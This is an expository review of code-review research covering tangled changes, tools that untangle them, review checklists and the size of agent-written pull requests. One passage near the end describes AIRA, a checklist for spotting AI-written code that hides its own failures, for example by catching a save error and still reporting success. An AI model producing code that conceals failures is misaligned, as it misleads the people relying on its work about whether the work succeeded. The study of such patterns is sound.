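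Reading the test first may make such a mistake easier or harder to catch. "An order of €50 pays €5" is easier to compare with the shop's rule than a "greater than" sign in the middle of a function. But a reviewer who doesn't have the rule at hand may mistake the test for the rule and be reassured when the code matches it. One survey respondent avoids this by reading the production code and deciding what should be tested before opening the tests. This is a good way to notice missing tests, but a reviewer who learns the rule from faulty code may still accept the wrong value. It would be safer to work out the charge for a €50 order from the shop's rule before opening either file.

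## Changes that mix several purposes and tools that split them

A test and the code it checks belong in the same change, but many changes also contain unrelated edits. A developer who is adding an option may notice a bug nearby, fix it, improve a few variable names and submit everything together. The result is a tangled change, a single code change that serves several unrelated purposes. The reviewer has to work out which purpose each edit serves before judging it, and researchers have built many tools that try to sort the edits automatically.

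### A bug fix, a rename and a new option

Suppose a program exports invoices to a spreadsheet. Its writeInvoice method builds a list of rows, one for each item on the invoice, and then adds up their amounts. One pull request makes six separate edits.

| Edit | Place | What the edit does | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ExportSettings | Declares a new setting, includeNotes | New option |
| 2 | SettingsPage, method show | Adds a checkbox for includeNotes | New option |
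| 3 | InvoiceExporter, method writeInvoice | Adds a last row for notes if includeNotes is on | New option |
| 4 | InvoiceExporter, method writeInvoice | Corrects the loop that adds up the amounts, which stopped one row too early | Bug fix |
| 5 | CustomerList, method sort | Renames the variable c to customer | Rename |
| 6 | MailingList, method send | Renames the variable c to customer | Rename |

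Purposes aren't always this distinct. Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), would count renaming a misleading method as part of a bug fix if the old name had caused the bug. The measured rate of tangled changes therefore depends partly on what the person counting treats as a separate purpose.

### How common tangled changes are

Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 changes linked to issue reports in five open-source Java projects. Depending on the project, 7% to 20% of the bug fixes clearly served more than one purpose. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 15%, but the detailed counts and a later journal version, *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models*, support 20%. Of the tangled changes they found, 73% mixed only two purposes.

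These percentages are minimums, because Herzig and Zeller left a change unclassified whenever they had doubts, as they did for 2,498 of the 3,047 bug fixes (82%). Of the 549 they did classify, 298 (54%) were tangled. That share is probably too high for bug fixes overall, because it is easier to recognize a tangled change from a commit message that names two issues than to be sure that a change has only one purpose.

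Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, found that 78 of 453 changes (17%) in four open-source Java projects were tangled, ranging from 8% to 29% by project. They classified every change in their sample, using the code where the commit message was unclear. Mao (2026), in *Atomizer*, cites estimates of 11% to 40%.

Tangling looks much worse when it is measured by line instead of by whole change. *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits* reports on a set of bug fixes in which four people labelled each line. Only an estimated 17% to 32% of the changed lines corrected the bug, but in production code alone the share was at least 66%. Much of the remainder was therefore in other files, such as tests and documentation, and few reviewers would call a bug fix tangled because it came with a test.

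### Grouping edits by definitions and uses

Barnett, Bird and colleagues, in *Helping developers help themselves* (2015), introduced ClusterChanges, a tool that sorts the edits in a change into groups. Freire (2016), in *Automatic Decomposition of Code Review Changesets in Open Source Software Projects*, rebuilt it for Java and describes the algorithm in full. It has four steps:

1. Divide the change into edits, each a run of neighbouring lines that are new or altered. If a run crosses from one method into another, divide it there.
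2. In the changed files, find every definition (the place where the code declares a method, field, variable or type) and every use of one.
3. Link two edits if one contains a definition that the other uses. Also link them if they are in the same method, or if both use a definition that is in the changed files but that the change itself leaves alone.
4. Put two edits in the same group if a chain of links connects them.

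In the invoice example, edit 1 declares includeNotes, and edits 2 and 3 use it, so the algorithm links edit 1 to both. It links edits 3 and 4 because they are in the same method. Nothing links edits 5 and 6, since each renamed variable exists only inside its own method. Both variables hold a Customer, but the file that defines Customer isn't part of the change, so the algorithm ignores this connection.

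The algorithm puts edits 1 to 4 in one group, edit 5 in another and edit 6 in a third. The number of groups matches the three purposes only by coincidence. The algorithm has split the rename in two and merged the bug fix with the new option.

The merge comes from the rule about edits in the same method, which Barnett and colleagues included because such edits are usually related and reviewers tend to read them together. The algorithm also examines only the new version of each file, so if the pull request had also deleted an old export method, the deletion would not appear in any group.

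### What the groups say about real changes

Barnett and colleagues ran ClusterChanges on 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office. According to Freire, 42% of these changes contained more than one substantial group, meaning a group that extends beyond a single edit or method. Freire's own version of ClusterChanges found more than one substantial group in 22% of 1,000 pull requests from ten popular open-source Java projects, where changes were generally smaller.

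Freire's upper limit of 22% for tangled pull requests leaves out purposes that need only a small edit. Freire treats 22% as the limit because the tool never grouped unrelated edits together in the pull requests Freire checked. But when Freire checked 50 of the pull requests outside the 22% by hand, two clearly mixed purposes. The invoice change would also be outside the 22%, since it has only one substantial group.

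There is also little evidence that the tool never merges unrelated edits. Barnett and colleagues found no wrong merges in a sample of 50 changes, and Freire found none in a second sample. However, only six changes in the first sample and two in the second showed signs of more than one purpose, and the tool can only make a wrong merge in a change that has more than one.

Splitting too much is easier to observe. Freire read 15 of the pull requests that had more than ten small groups and found that the most common cause of the excess splitting was a repeated edit, such as the same rename in several methods. The tool also missed connections through code outside the changed files and between methods that a framework calls indirectly.

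### Other ways to untangle a change

Tao and Kim's tool would probably handle the rename better. It links two changed lines if both changes affect only formatting, if one line depends on the other, or if the edits resemble each other. For example, when a developer added the same call to five return statements, the tool grouped those edits together. But the resemblance has to be close. When a developer removed two unnecessary type conversions, one marked "long" and the other "int", the tool put them in different groups.

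In the invoice example, this tool would probably keep the bug fix with the new option, although it has no rule about edits in the same method. Edit 3 adds a row to the list that the loop in edit 4 goes through, so one edit affects the other.

Herzig and Zeller's algorithm scores each pair of edits for signs that they are connected, such as how close together they are, whether they use the same variables and how often developers had changed the two files together. It then merges the highest-scoring pair and repeats this until it has the required number of groups.

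Later researchers trained neural networks to recognise related edits, often by representing the change as a graph. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) notes that these methods often fail to recover what the developer intended. Its less ambitious approach uses a language model to name the purposes in a commit, without identifying which lines serve each one. That might be enough for a team that only wants to ask the author to split the change.

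Other recent tools use language models to do the splitting. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) presents ColaUntangle, which uses several language-model agents to analyze different kinds of connection between edits. Mao's Atomizer also uses several agents and groups edits by their apparent purpose. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), Jiang, Kim and colleagues tested a Python version of Atomizer on patches written by a coding agent.

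| Method | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Zeller | Single-purpose Java changes that the researchers combined | About 80% of edits in the right group with two purposes, 66% with three, 58% with four |
| ClusterChanges | 20 real changes at Microsoft, judged by their own authors | 16 judged correct and complete |
| Tao and Kim | 78 real tangled Java changes | 54 (69%) split exactly as three people had agreed to split them |
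| ColaUntangle | 1,612 C# and about 14,000 Java tangled commits | 44% (C#) and 82% (Java) better than the best earlier method |
| Atomizer, Python version | 131 real patches by a coding agent | 74% of the resulting series of commits could run at every step |

The methods can't be ranked from these results, because each result measures something different. ColaUntangle's improvements are relative, so a gain of 82% could mean a rise from 20% to 36% or from 50% to 91%. Herzig and Zeller matched groups to purposes in whichever way fitted best, so with two purposes even a useless method would get about half of the edits right. They also gave the algorithm the number of groups, which a review tool wouldn't have.

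When researchers combine separate changes artificially, they know the correct way to split them. Herzig and Zeller tried to make their combinations realistic by joining changes to nearby code, or consecutive changes by the same developer. Even so, two changes that were finished separately may be easier to split than a bug fix and an option that a developer wrote together in one method.

Tao and Kim used real changes and a strict standard, which makes their 69% easier to interpret. But they calculated it only for changes they already knew to be tangled. The other 375 changes in their sample had a single purpose. If the tool had needlessly split one in five of those, it would have produced 75 bad splits alongside its 54 good ones.

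Jiang and colleagues object that agreement with a reference split doesn't show that a split is useful. They instead checked whether the project's tests could still be loaded after each commit in the series. Atomizer did hardly better by this standard than making one commit per file, which worked for 72.5% of the patches. Their own tool, RucTangle, succeeded on all 131, partly because it merges neighbouring commits whenever the code between them won't run.

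Coding agents that had to repair faulty patches were also given RucTangle's commits. The success rates of the two main models rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and from 30.8% to 36.0%. However, the agents also received the result of an automatic search for the commit that had introduced the fault, so the improvement may be due as much to that hint as to the splitting. It is also weak evidence about human reviewers.

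### Whether reviewers do better with a split change

Barnett and colleagues interviewed 20 Microsoft developers shortly after they had submitted a change that the tool split into several groups. All 20 thought the tool could help people understand changes, and 18 wanted to use it on their next ones. Because these developers had written the changes and already knew what each edit was for, their answers are good evidence of whether the groups made sense, but not of whether a reviewer would find more bugs.

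Tao and Kim tested understanding directly by asking 18 computer science students questions about 12 tangled changes, half listed by file and half by the tool's groups. The average score was 9.4 with the groups and 7.9 without (p = 0.01). The students took about 41 minutes with the groups and 36 without, so there was no sign that grouping saved time.

The scores were higher partly because several questions asked which issues a change addressed, or which edits didn't fit its main pattern, and a correct grouping reveals much of the answer. The researchers also chose only changes that the tool had split correctly, so the experiment can't show how much harm a wrong split does. They planned to test badly split changes later.

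One of the 12 changes does show how grouping could expose a bug. A developer working on Ant, a tool for building software, had renamed a method's parameter but left the old name in the line that used it. Tao and Kim's tool put this rename in its own group, where the mismatch is easier to see. The project's tests missed the mistake, and the developer corrected it two revisions later.

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* reports the most direct test of review itself. Di Biase and colleagues recruited 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students to review a change to JPacman, a small Java game used for teaching. The change gave one of the enemies new behaviour and also moved a method from the individual enemy classes into their shared parent class. It had about 100 lines in seven files and contained three seeded defects.

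Participants first added three features to the game to get to know the code. The researchers then randomly gave half of them the change as one pull request and the other half the same change split into two, one for each purpose. They balanced the groups for experience and set no time limit.

| Result for 14 reviewers | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
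| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more defects, but with so few participants, a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Based on the published averages and their spread, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more defects found per reviewer with the split version.

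Of these results, only false alarms, where a reviewer reports a problem that doesn't exist, differed significantly. One reviewer of the tangled version wanted to move a method because they thought only one class used it, but other classes in the hierarchy used it too. The published figures imply that 6 of the 14 reviewers with the tangled version raised one false alarm each, compared with 1 of the 14 with the split version. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.08 instead of 0.03, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several outcomes. Splitting changes could plausibly reduce false alarms, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

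Di Biase and colleagues also list more suggested improvements among the effects of splitting, with a total of 19 when changes were split and 7 when they were not. The number varied so much between reviewers that this difference could easily be due to chance.

Screen recordings offer a possible reason for the fewer false alarms. Reviewers of the split version opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in more often than reviewers of the tangled version did. This is one researcher's interpretation of a few recordings, but it suggests that a narrower change may leave people more time or willingness to check the surrounding code.

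Participants with the split version rated the change as better structured and more logically divided, and some reviewers of the tangled version asked for separate pull requests. But both groups understood the purpose of the change equally well. Participants who were enthusiastic in the tool studies may likewise have preferred a tidier change without reviewing it any better.

The change was also small. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers found a larger share of the defects in small changes, so splitting might help more with a change of 1,000 lines than with one of 100. The two studies of reviewers also tested different remedies. Tao and Kim grouped the edits on one screen, whereas di Biase and colleagues created separate pull requests, which reviewers had to open one after the other.

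### Defects that arise between the parts

Splitting a change into separate pull requests may slow reviewers down. In the JPacman experiment, reviewers took an average of 388 seconds to find a second defect after the first in the split version, compared with 263 seconds in the tangled one. The difference wasn't significant and was based on only six reviewers in each group. Di Biase and colleagues suggest that reviewers took longer because they had to switch to another pull request and learn different code.

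More seriously, a split can hide a delocalized defect, as with the jEdit change. The invoice change contains one. Edit 3 adds a row for notes at the end of the list, and edit 4 makes the loop include the last row in the total. With the new option on, the last row contains text instead of an amount, and the export crashes. The bug fix works without the new option, and the notes row would cause no crash with the old loop.

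Someone who reads both edits in one pull request has a fair chance of noticing this. If the author submits them separately and two colleagues review them at the same time, neither sees the other edit. If the option is merged first, the reviewer of the bug fix can find the notes row in the surrounding code, but the diff no longer marks it as new. ClusterChanges grouped the bug fix with the option, which seemed like a mistake but would have kept the two edits together.

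Di Biase and colleagues didn't report separately on defects that depend on both parts, so their experiment can't show how often splitting hides them. Such defects are probably rare when the purposes are unrelated. Moving the two renames into their own pull request would carry almost no risk and would leave the reviewer less to read alongside the option and the bug fix.

Even edits that serve one purpose can be impossible to separate safely. Jiang and colleagues describe a patch that replaces a program's only available storage system, "local", with "sqlite" and changes the default to match. Committing either edit first would leave the default referring to a system that isn't available, and the program would fail to start, so both edits have to go into the same commit.

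The author of a change usually knows about such connections and is in the best position to split it. Di Biase and colleagues recommend that authors do so before asking for a review, and expect it to take little effort, though they didn't measure this. Splitting is easiest when the author keeps the purposes apart from the start. Once a bug fix and a new option are in the same method, the author has to separate them line by line and test each version again. A display that groups the edits within one pull request may then work better, because the reviewer can focus on one purpose at a time and still see the others.

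## Checklists and step-by-step review guidance

A small or well-organised change is easier to read, but the reviewer still has to remember what to look for. With a checklist, the reviewer can take one question at a time and search the code for the answer, instead of keeping every possible fault in mind. The list can also include things that reviewers normally skip, such as null values, which otherwise come up only if a colleague happens to mention them.

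A specific checklist question can also change how a reviewer searches, while a general one such as "Is the logic correct?" would not help. A reviewer who believes that the jEdit change works may mentally move a column one place and be satisfied. To answer whether every call passes its arguments in the order the method expects, the same reviewer has to compare the call with the method, which makes the swapped arguments hard to miss.

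Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, collected advice on writing review checklists. Each item should require a specific answer, concern an issue relevant to the code and state its scope, for example "for each method". A reviewer who knows the scope can finish one method before reading the next, and so has less to remember. But every item takes time, and a reviewer who has finished the checklist may wrongly assume that the review is complete.

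### Checklists and other ways to inspect

Researchers studied checklists mostly in formal inspections, comparing them with more directive methods and with ad hoc reading, in which people search however they like. The table shows how an inspector might apply each method to the jEdit change.

| Method | What the inspector does |
|---|---|
| Checklist | Answers general questions, such as whether every range check has the right limits |
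| Scenario-based reading | Follows a procedure for one kind of fault, such as comparing every call with the method it calls, while colleagues look for other kinds |
| Usage-based reading | Traces what users do, most important tasks first, such as dragging a column from position 1 to position 3 |
| Abstraction-driven reading | Writes a short description of what each method does, starting with methods that depend least on other code |

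In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta used 18 professional developers to repeat an experiment previously run with 48 graduate students. Teams of three inspected requirements documents for a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control, which contained 42 and 26 known faults. Ad hoc readers received only a classification of faults, while checklist readers also received detailed questions taken from industrial checklists. In the scenario teams, each member followed a procedure covering a different part of the checklist. Among both students and professionals, the scenario teams found a larger share of the faults than the other teams, and checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers.

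The scenario teams had step-by-step procedures, but they also divided the work. The experiment can't show which of these helped, so a team might get some of the benefit just by giving each member a third of an ordinary checklist.

Comparisons of checklists with the other two methods have had mixed results. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin found that usage-based readers were better than checklist readers at finding the faults that matter most to users. In Dunsmore and colleagues' experiment with 69 students, the checklist was the most effective of three techniques, ahead of abstraction-driven reading and a technique based on use cases. These results are compatible because readers can find more of the serious faults while finding fewer faults overall. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also cite two studies in which scenario methods did better than checklists and two that did not support explicit strategies.

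*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) summarises several student experiments that disagree on whether a checklist is better than no method. Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist reported more real issues and half as many false ones, but Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference from ad hoc reading. Rong and colleagues found that checklists could help guide students through a code review.

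Records of 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years contained no evidence that checklists significantly improved the results. Some engineers found ten times as many faults per hour as others, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

Checklists may have benefits besides finding defects. In *Checklist based reading's influence on a developer's understanding* (2008), participants said that inspecting code with a checklist had helped them understand it and made it easier to modify. Those who found more defects were also more successful at adding new functions, though better programmers would probably do better at both.

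### The same checklist, with and without guidance

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested checklists in modern code review. They published their plan before collecting data and recruited 70 Java developers from one outsourcing company in India, who took part as paid work. Three did not answer the final questionnaire, so the analysis covers 67, of whom 71.6% did not commonly review code.

The participants reviewed the three jEdit changes that Baum and colleagues had used, the small one and the larger changes A and B. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions for all three reviews:

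- No guidance.
- A checklist of 18 items beside the code. At least one item related to each defect without giving away its location. Participants could skip items but received a warning if they did.
- A guided checklist with the same items. The tool went through the change class by class and method by method, highlighted the relevant code and showed only the items that applied to it. Participants had to tick each item before continuing.

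The researchers expected both checklists to help, especially with the larger changes.

| Change | Average result | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Defects found | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Small | Defects found per hour | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Small | Time | 14 min | 13 min | 25 min |
| A | Defects found | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| A | Defects found per hour | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
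| A | Time | 15 min | 19 min | 28 min |
| B | Defects found | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| B | Defects found per hour | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| B | Time | 17 min | 17 min | 29 min |

The hourly rates are conversions, because the published table gives percentage points per minute under the label "defects found per minute".

Two results favoured guidance. On the small change, people with the guided checklist found a significantly larger share of the defects than people without guidance (p < 0.05). On change B, people with the plain checklist found significantly more defects per hour (p < 0.05), with weaker evidence that they found a larger share (p < 0.1). Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that a guided checklist suits simple reviews and a plain one suits complex ones.

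The evidence for this is very weak. The published averages and group sizes imply that 20 people with the checklist found 8 defects in change B between them, while 25 people without guidance found 3. On the small change, 15 people with the guided checklist found 9 defects and 27 people without guidance found 6. A few lucky finds could have changed either result. The researchers compared the groups in pairs, adjusting for multiple comparisons, and found no difference in performance that was significant at the 5% level. The guided checklist's advantage on the small change also disappeared after they accounted for stress, hours already worked and review time.

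On each of the three changes, at least half of the participants in every group found no defects, though the typical participant found at least one across all three. Participants in Baum and colleagues' experiment did much better on the same changes, finding 59% of the defects in the small one. The developers in India also correctly answered only about 1.4 of the four questions about how change A worked. A checklist can remind people to check a method's limits, but it won't help much if they don't understand the method. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about experienced reviewers, who might benefit from guidance more or less than these participants did.

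### Why more guidance may not help

The researchers suggest that the guided checklist did poorly on the larger changes because it took away reviewers' autonomy. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure autonomy or test a version that let them skip steps.

The number of steps may also matter. If six items apply to every method, a change with ten methods produces sixty prompts. Over the three reviews, people with the guided checklist averaged 82 minutes, compared with 51 for those without guidance. The medians were closer, at 53 and 42 minutes, so a few very slow reviewers account for much of the gap. Those who took longer also rated the guided checklist as less usable.

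Step-by-step guidance could also hide delocalized defects. A tool that highlights one method at a time gives the reviewer less to think about, but it could make bugs like the swapped arguments harder to notice. A guided checklist could solve this by showing each call beside the method it calls. The researchers analysed all defects together, so their results don't show whether this was a problem.

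### More load and better results

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether checklists work by lowering cognitive load. After each review, participants answered 12 questions, half about how demanding the task was and half about how much effort they put in. On change B, people with the plain checklist reported significantly less load than people without guidance (4.7 against 5.3 on a 1-to-7 scale). There was no significant reduction on the other two changes, or with the guided checklist on any change.

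If checklists work this way, people who report less load should find more defects. But on the small change, each extra point of reported load was associated with finding about 7.5 percentage points more of the defects (p < 0.05). Change A showed a weaker tendency in the same direction (3.6 percentage points, p < 0.1), and change B showed no clear relationship.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues still see initial evidence for their theory in change B, where the checklist was associated with both lower cognitive load and better results. But load did not predict performance on that change, so the improvement may be unrelated to load. They had planned to formally test whether load explained the effect of guidance, but dropped the test because guidance had no clear effect.

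The ratings don't rule out the theory either, because they combine the demands of the task with the effort people chose to make. A reviewer who gives up after five minutes may report little effort and find nothing. Finding a bug could also make a task seem more demanding afterwards. A checklist might reduce extraneous load but leave people more capacity for useful thinking, so their total load might not fall. But if both higher and lower ratings can support the theory, the ratings can't test it. Researchers would need to measure each kind of load separately.

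A simpler explanation is that a checklist helps by prompting reviewers to look for particular types of defect. Experimenters could test this with two checklists of the same length and format, only one of which mentions the type of defect in the code. Both should help if reviewers benefit mainly from an organised way of reading, but only the relevant one should help if they benefit from the prompt.

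### One sentence about security

Braz and colleagues came close to testing a prompt by itself. Their 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code contained two security flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

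One group received ordinary review instructions. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability was. Two of these groups also received a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The tailored checklist had only the seven questions relevant to this code.

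| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. It also describes reviewers who focused on security as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, which is another odds ratio reported as a ratio of probabilities. For both flaws together, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5.

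This is strong evidence that people can overlook flaws they are able to find. Several participants with ordinary instructions said they had concentrated on other things, such as the structure of the code. However, the instruction to focus on security may have worked partly because it suggested there was something to find, so the same sentence at the top of every pull request would probably have less effect. The two flaws were the only deliberate bugs in the code, so the experiment can't show whether people who focused on security overlooked other problems.

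The checklists added little or nothing, but the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. For the two checklist groups combined, the 95% interval for the difference from the group given only the instruction runs from about 19 percentage points worse to 19 points better for the password in the log, and from 16 points worse to 21 points better for MD5.

Participants' explanations suggest when a checklist can help. One had overlooked what the program wrote to the log, then read the relevant checklist item and went back to check. But another participant with a checklist wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". To help someone who doesn't know this, an item would have to name MD5 or link to a list of outdated methods, not just ask whether the program uses a secure method.

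A team that wants reviewers to consider security could start with a one-sentence request, which takes almost no effort and has better evidence behind it than a long checklist.

### Checklists written by AI

Braz and colleagues wrote the tailored checklist by hand to imitate what an automatic tool might one day produce. Language models can now write such checklists for each change, but the results with the handmade one are still the most relevant evidence on how much generated checklists would help reviewers. The handmade checklist was close to ideal because the researchers knew which flaws the code contained. A model that overlooks a flaw may leave it off the list, which may make the reviewer less likely to look for it.

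Recent work has focused on automated review. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) uses generated lists of issues to improve reviews written by a language model, not by people.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) presents a 15-item checklist for finding places where AI-written code hides its own failures. In one example, a function tries to save data, catches the error when this fails, and still reports success. A scanner can check 13 of the items, and the other two need a person. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 per file in 955 written by people. This suggests that hidden failures deserve a place on a checklist, although some of the patterns the scanner flags may be deliberate. The comparison did not test whether the checklist helps human reviewers.

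### A checklist for the discount change

The earlier example of an online shop that adds expiry dates to its discount codes shows what a short checklist might look like. The checkout page calls isValid to check each code's expiry date, which is empty for codes that never expire. The findings in the table support asking about each topic on the list, but nobody has tested the list as a whole.

| Question for the reviewer | Finding behind it | Likely blind spot |
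|---|---|---|
| Under the shop's rules, does a code still work on its expiry day, and does the test expect the same? | Reviewers found more of the bugs in tests when they read the tests first | The rule may be ambiguous and mislead the reviewer as well as the author |
| What does isValid do if the date is empty? | A comment about one null bug helped reviewers find a second | Other unusual dates, such as one from a different time zone |
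| Does the checkout page pass isValid what it expects and use the answer correctly? | Reviewers found swapped arguments less often in a large change than in a small one | Other code that calls isValid but isn't part of the change |
| If isValid fails with an error, does the checkout page accept the code anyway? | Parris found more signs of hidden failures in files attributed to AI | The shop may accept the code on purpose so that customers can finish their orders |
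| Does the program write customers' details to a log? | In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a request to focus on security helped reviewers find a password in a log | Other security problems, such as discount codes that are easy to guess |

The second question could become an automated test, leaving people one fewer item to check. None of the questions covers a code that is valid when the customer opens the checkout page but expires before they pay. A reviewer might think of this case while imagining a customer using the shop, so it makes sense to read the change once without the list and then again with it.

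## Size and volume of agent-written changes

A checklist doesn't reduce the amount of code a reviewer has to read, and coding agents, which plan, write and submit changes with little human input, may increase it. The evidence is mixed on whether agent-written changes are larger than human ones, though people often assume that they are and that every limit tied to size therefore gets worse. There is stronger evidence that agents increase the number of changes.

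### How many changes reach a reviewer

According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The paper also cites Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros used data from 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros has a commercial interest in such figures, and much else may have changed between the two periods.

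The number of changes per reviewer matters more than the total number of changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Of these, 77.8% reported an increase in pull requests needing review since agent-written ones became common in their projects. For 57.7%, the increase was moderate or significant.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests after their projects adopted GitHub Copilot's automatic reviewer. Bots opened more and larger pull requests, while those that people opened became smaller. Because the study measures the effect of an AI that reviews code, the 10% is not an estimate of what agents that write code add to the workload.

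### How large the changes are

Most comparisons use AIDev, a public dataset of about 930,000 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Researchers often use only the 33,596 from more popular projects, which agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of these and Anthropic's Claude Code only 1%, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), so an average over this subset mostly describes Codex.

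Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and compared them with 567 that the same people had submitted to the same projects without it. The median pull request changed two files in both groups. Those written with Claude Code added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the others, and the two groups deleted about the same number. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared five agents with people in about 280 repositories. The median number of files changed was three for both, but agents changed about a quarter of a standard deviation more lines.

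By contrast, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that human pull requests touched more files and changed more lines than agent-written ones. It compared 24,014 merged agent-written pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones. The comparison pools different repositories, so the difference may partly reflect where people use agents. The paper also describes the human pull requests as having more commits, but its published totals give an average of 18 per agent-written pull request and fewer than 5 per human one. A few agent-written pull requests with hundreds of commits could explain this discrepancy, but it is still a reason for caution.

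Comparing only merged changes probably also makes agent-written changes look smaller than they are. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites two studies in which projects merged larger agent-written changes less often. A reviewer still has to deal with a large change that the project later rejects.

Agents also differ from one another. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people in Python repositories. The table shows the chance, calculated from the paper's results, that a randomly chosen agent-written pull request is larger than a randomly chosen human-written one, counting ties as half. 50% means no difference.

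| Agent | Chance of changing more files | Chance of changing more lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63% | 64% |
| Devin | 52% | 63% |
| Codex | 48% | 45% |
| Cursor | 44% | 48% |
| Copilot | 41% | 41% |

The differences in files changed for Devin and Codex, and in lines changed for Cursor, were not statistically significant. Even the largest difference is moderate, since a human change is bigger than a Claude Code change about a third of the time. The ranking may also reflect users more than agents, because developers may give Claude Code bigger jobs.

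The size of a change also depends on the kind of task. For changes meant to make a program faster, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) gives medians of 130.5 changed lines for agents and 81 for people. The agents' changes lengthened the affected files only slightly more than the human changes did, and the two did not differ in their effect on the code's average complexity.

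Most of these figures describe the agents of 2025, which are several generations old. The human groups probably also include code that people wrote with AI without disclosing it, which would hide part of any difference. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed developers in July and August 2026, and 60% said they now encountered overly large changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said less often.

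### Several purposes and more tests

Watanabe and colleagues also classified 213 of the merged Claude Code pull requests and 221 of the human ones by purpose. They found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 12.2% of the human ones. Jiang and colleagues also assume that agent-written patches are often tangled.

But the categories are kinds of work, such as "feature", "test" and "documentation", so a feature that comes with its tests counts as having two purposes. The three most common combinations were tests with a feature, a refactoring (a restructuring that keeps the code's behaviour) or a bug fix. Of the 213 pull requests, 85 (39.9%) had several purposes, 40 included work on tests and 47 included work on documentation. All 85 could therefore be single changes with their own tests or documentation, though this is unlikely. So the 39.9% figure does not measure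 how many agent-written changes are tangled in a way that makes them harder to review.

The difference in tests is clearer. Work on tests appeared in 18.8% of the agent's pull requests and 4.5% of the human ones. The agent also wrote longer descriptions, with a median of 355 words against 56. A reviewer of a typical Claude Code change therefore has about 24 more lines of code and 300 more words of explanation to read.

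### What this means for the limits that depend on size

The difference in median size, 24 added lines versus 48, is too small to support strong predictions about working memory. It is much smaller than the difference between small and large changes in the experiment by Baum and colleagues, and experienced reviewers often read much longer changes straight through. Reviewers would miss more bugs in the typical agent-written change only if detection starts to drop well below the sizes in the experiment. The prediction is more plausible for the largest changes, but the medians don't show how common those are.

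A short change can still demand a lot of memory if the reviewer has to know code outside it. In one of Farrag's examples, an agent edited some documentation, and the reviewer pointed out that people more often used a different function, which was in a file the change didn't touch. Farrag's program found such references to existing code in 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agent-written pull requests, though it misses many. The odds of a comment containing one were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository, which would raise 6.5% to about 8.6%. The pattern was similar for human pull requests, and there was no robust sign that agents need more of these pointers.

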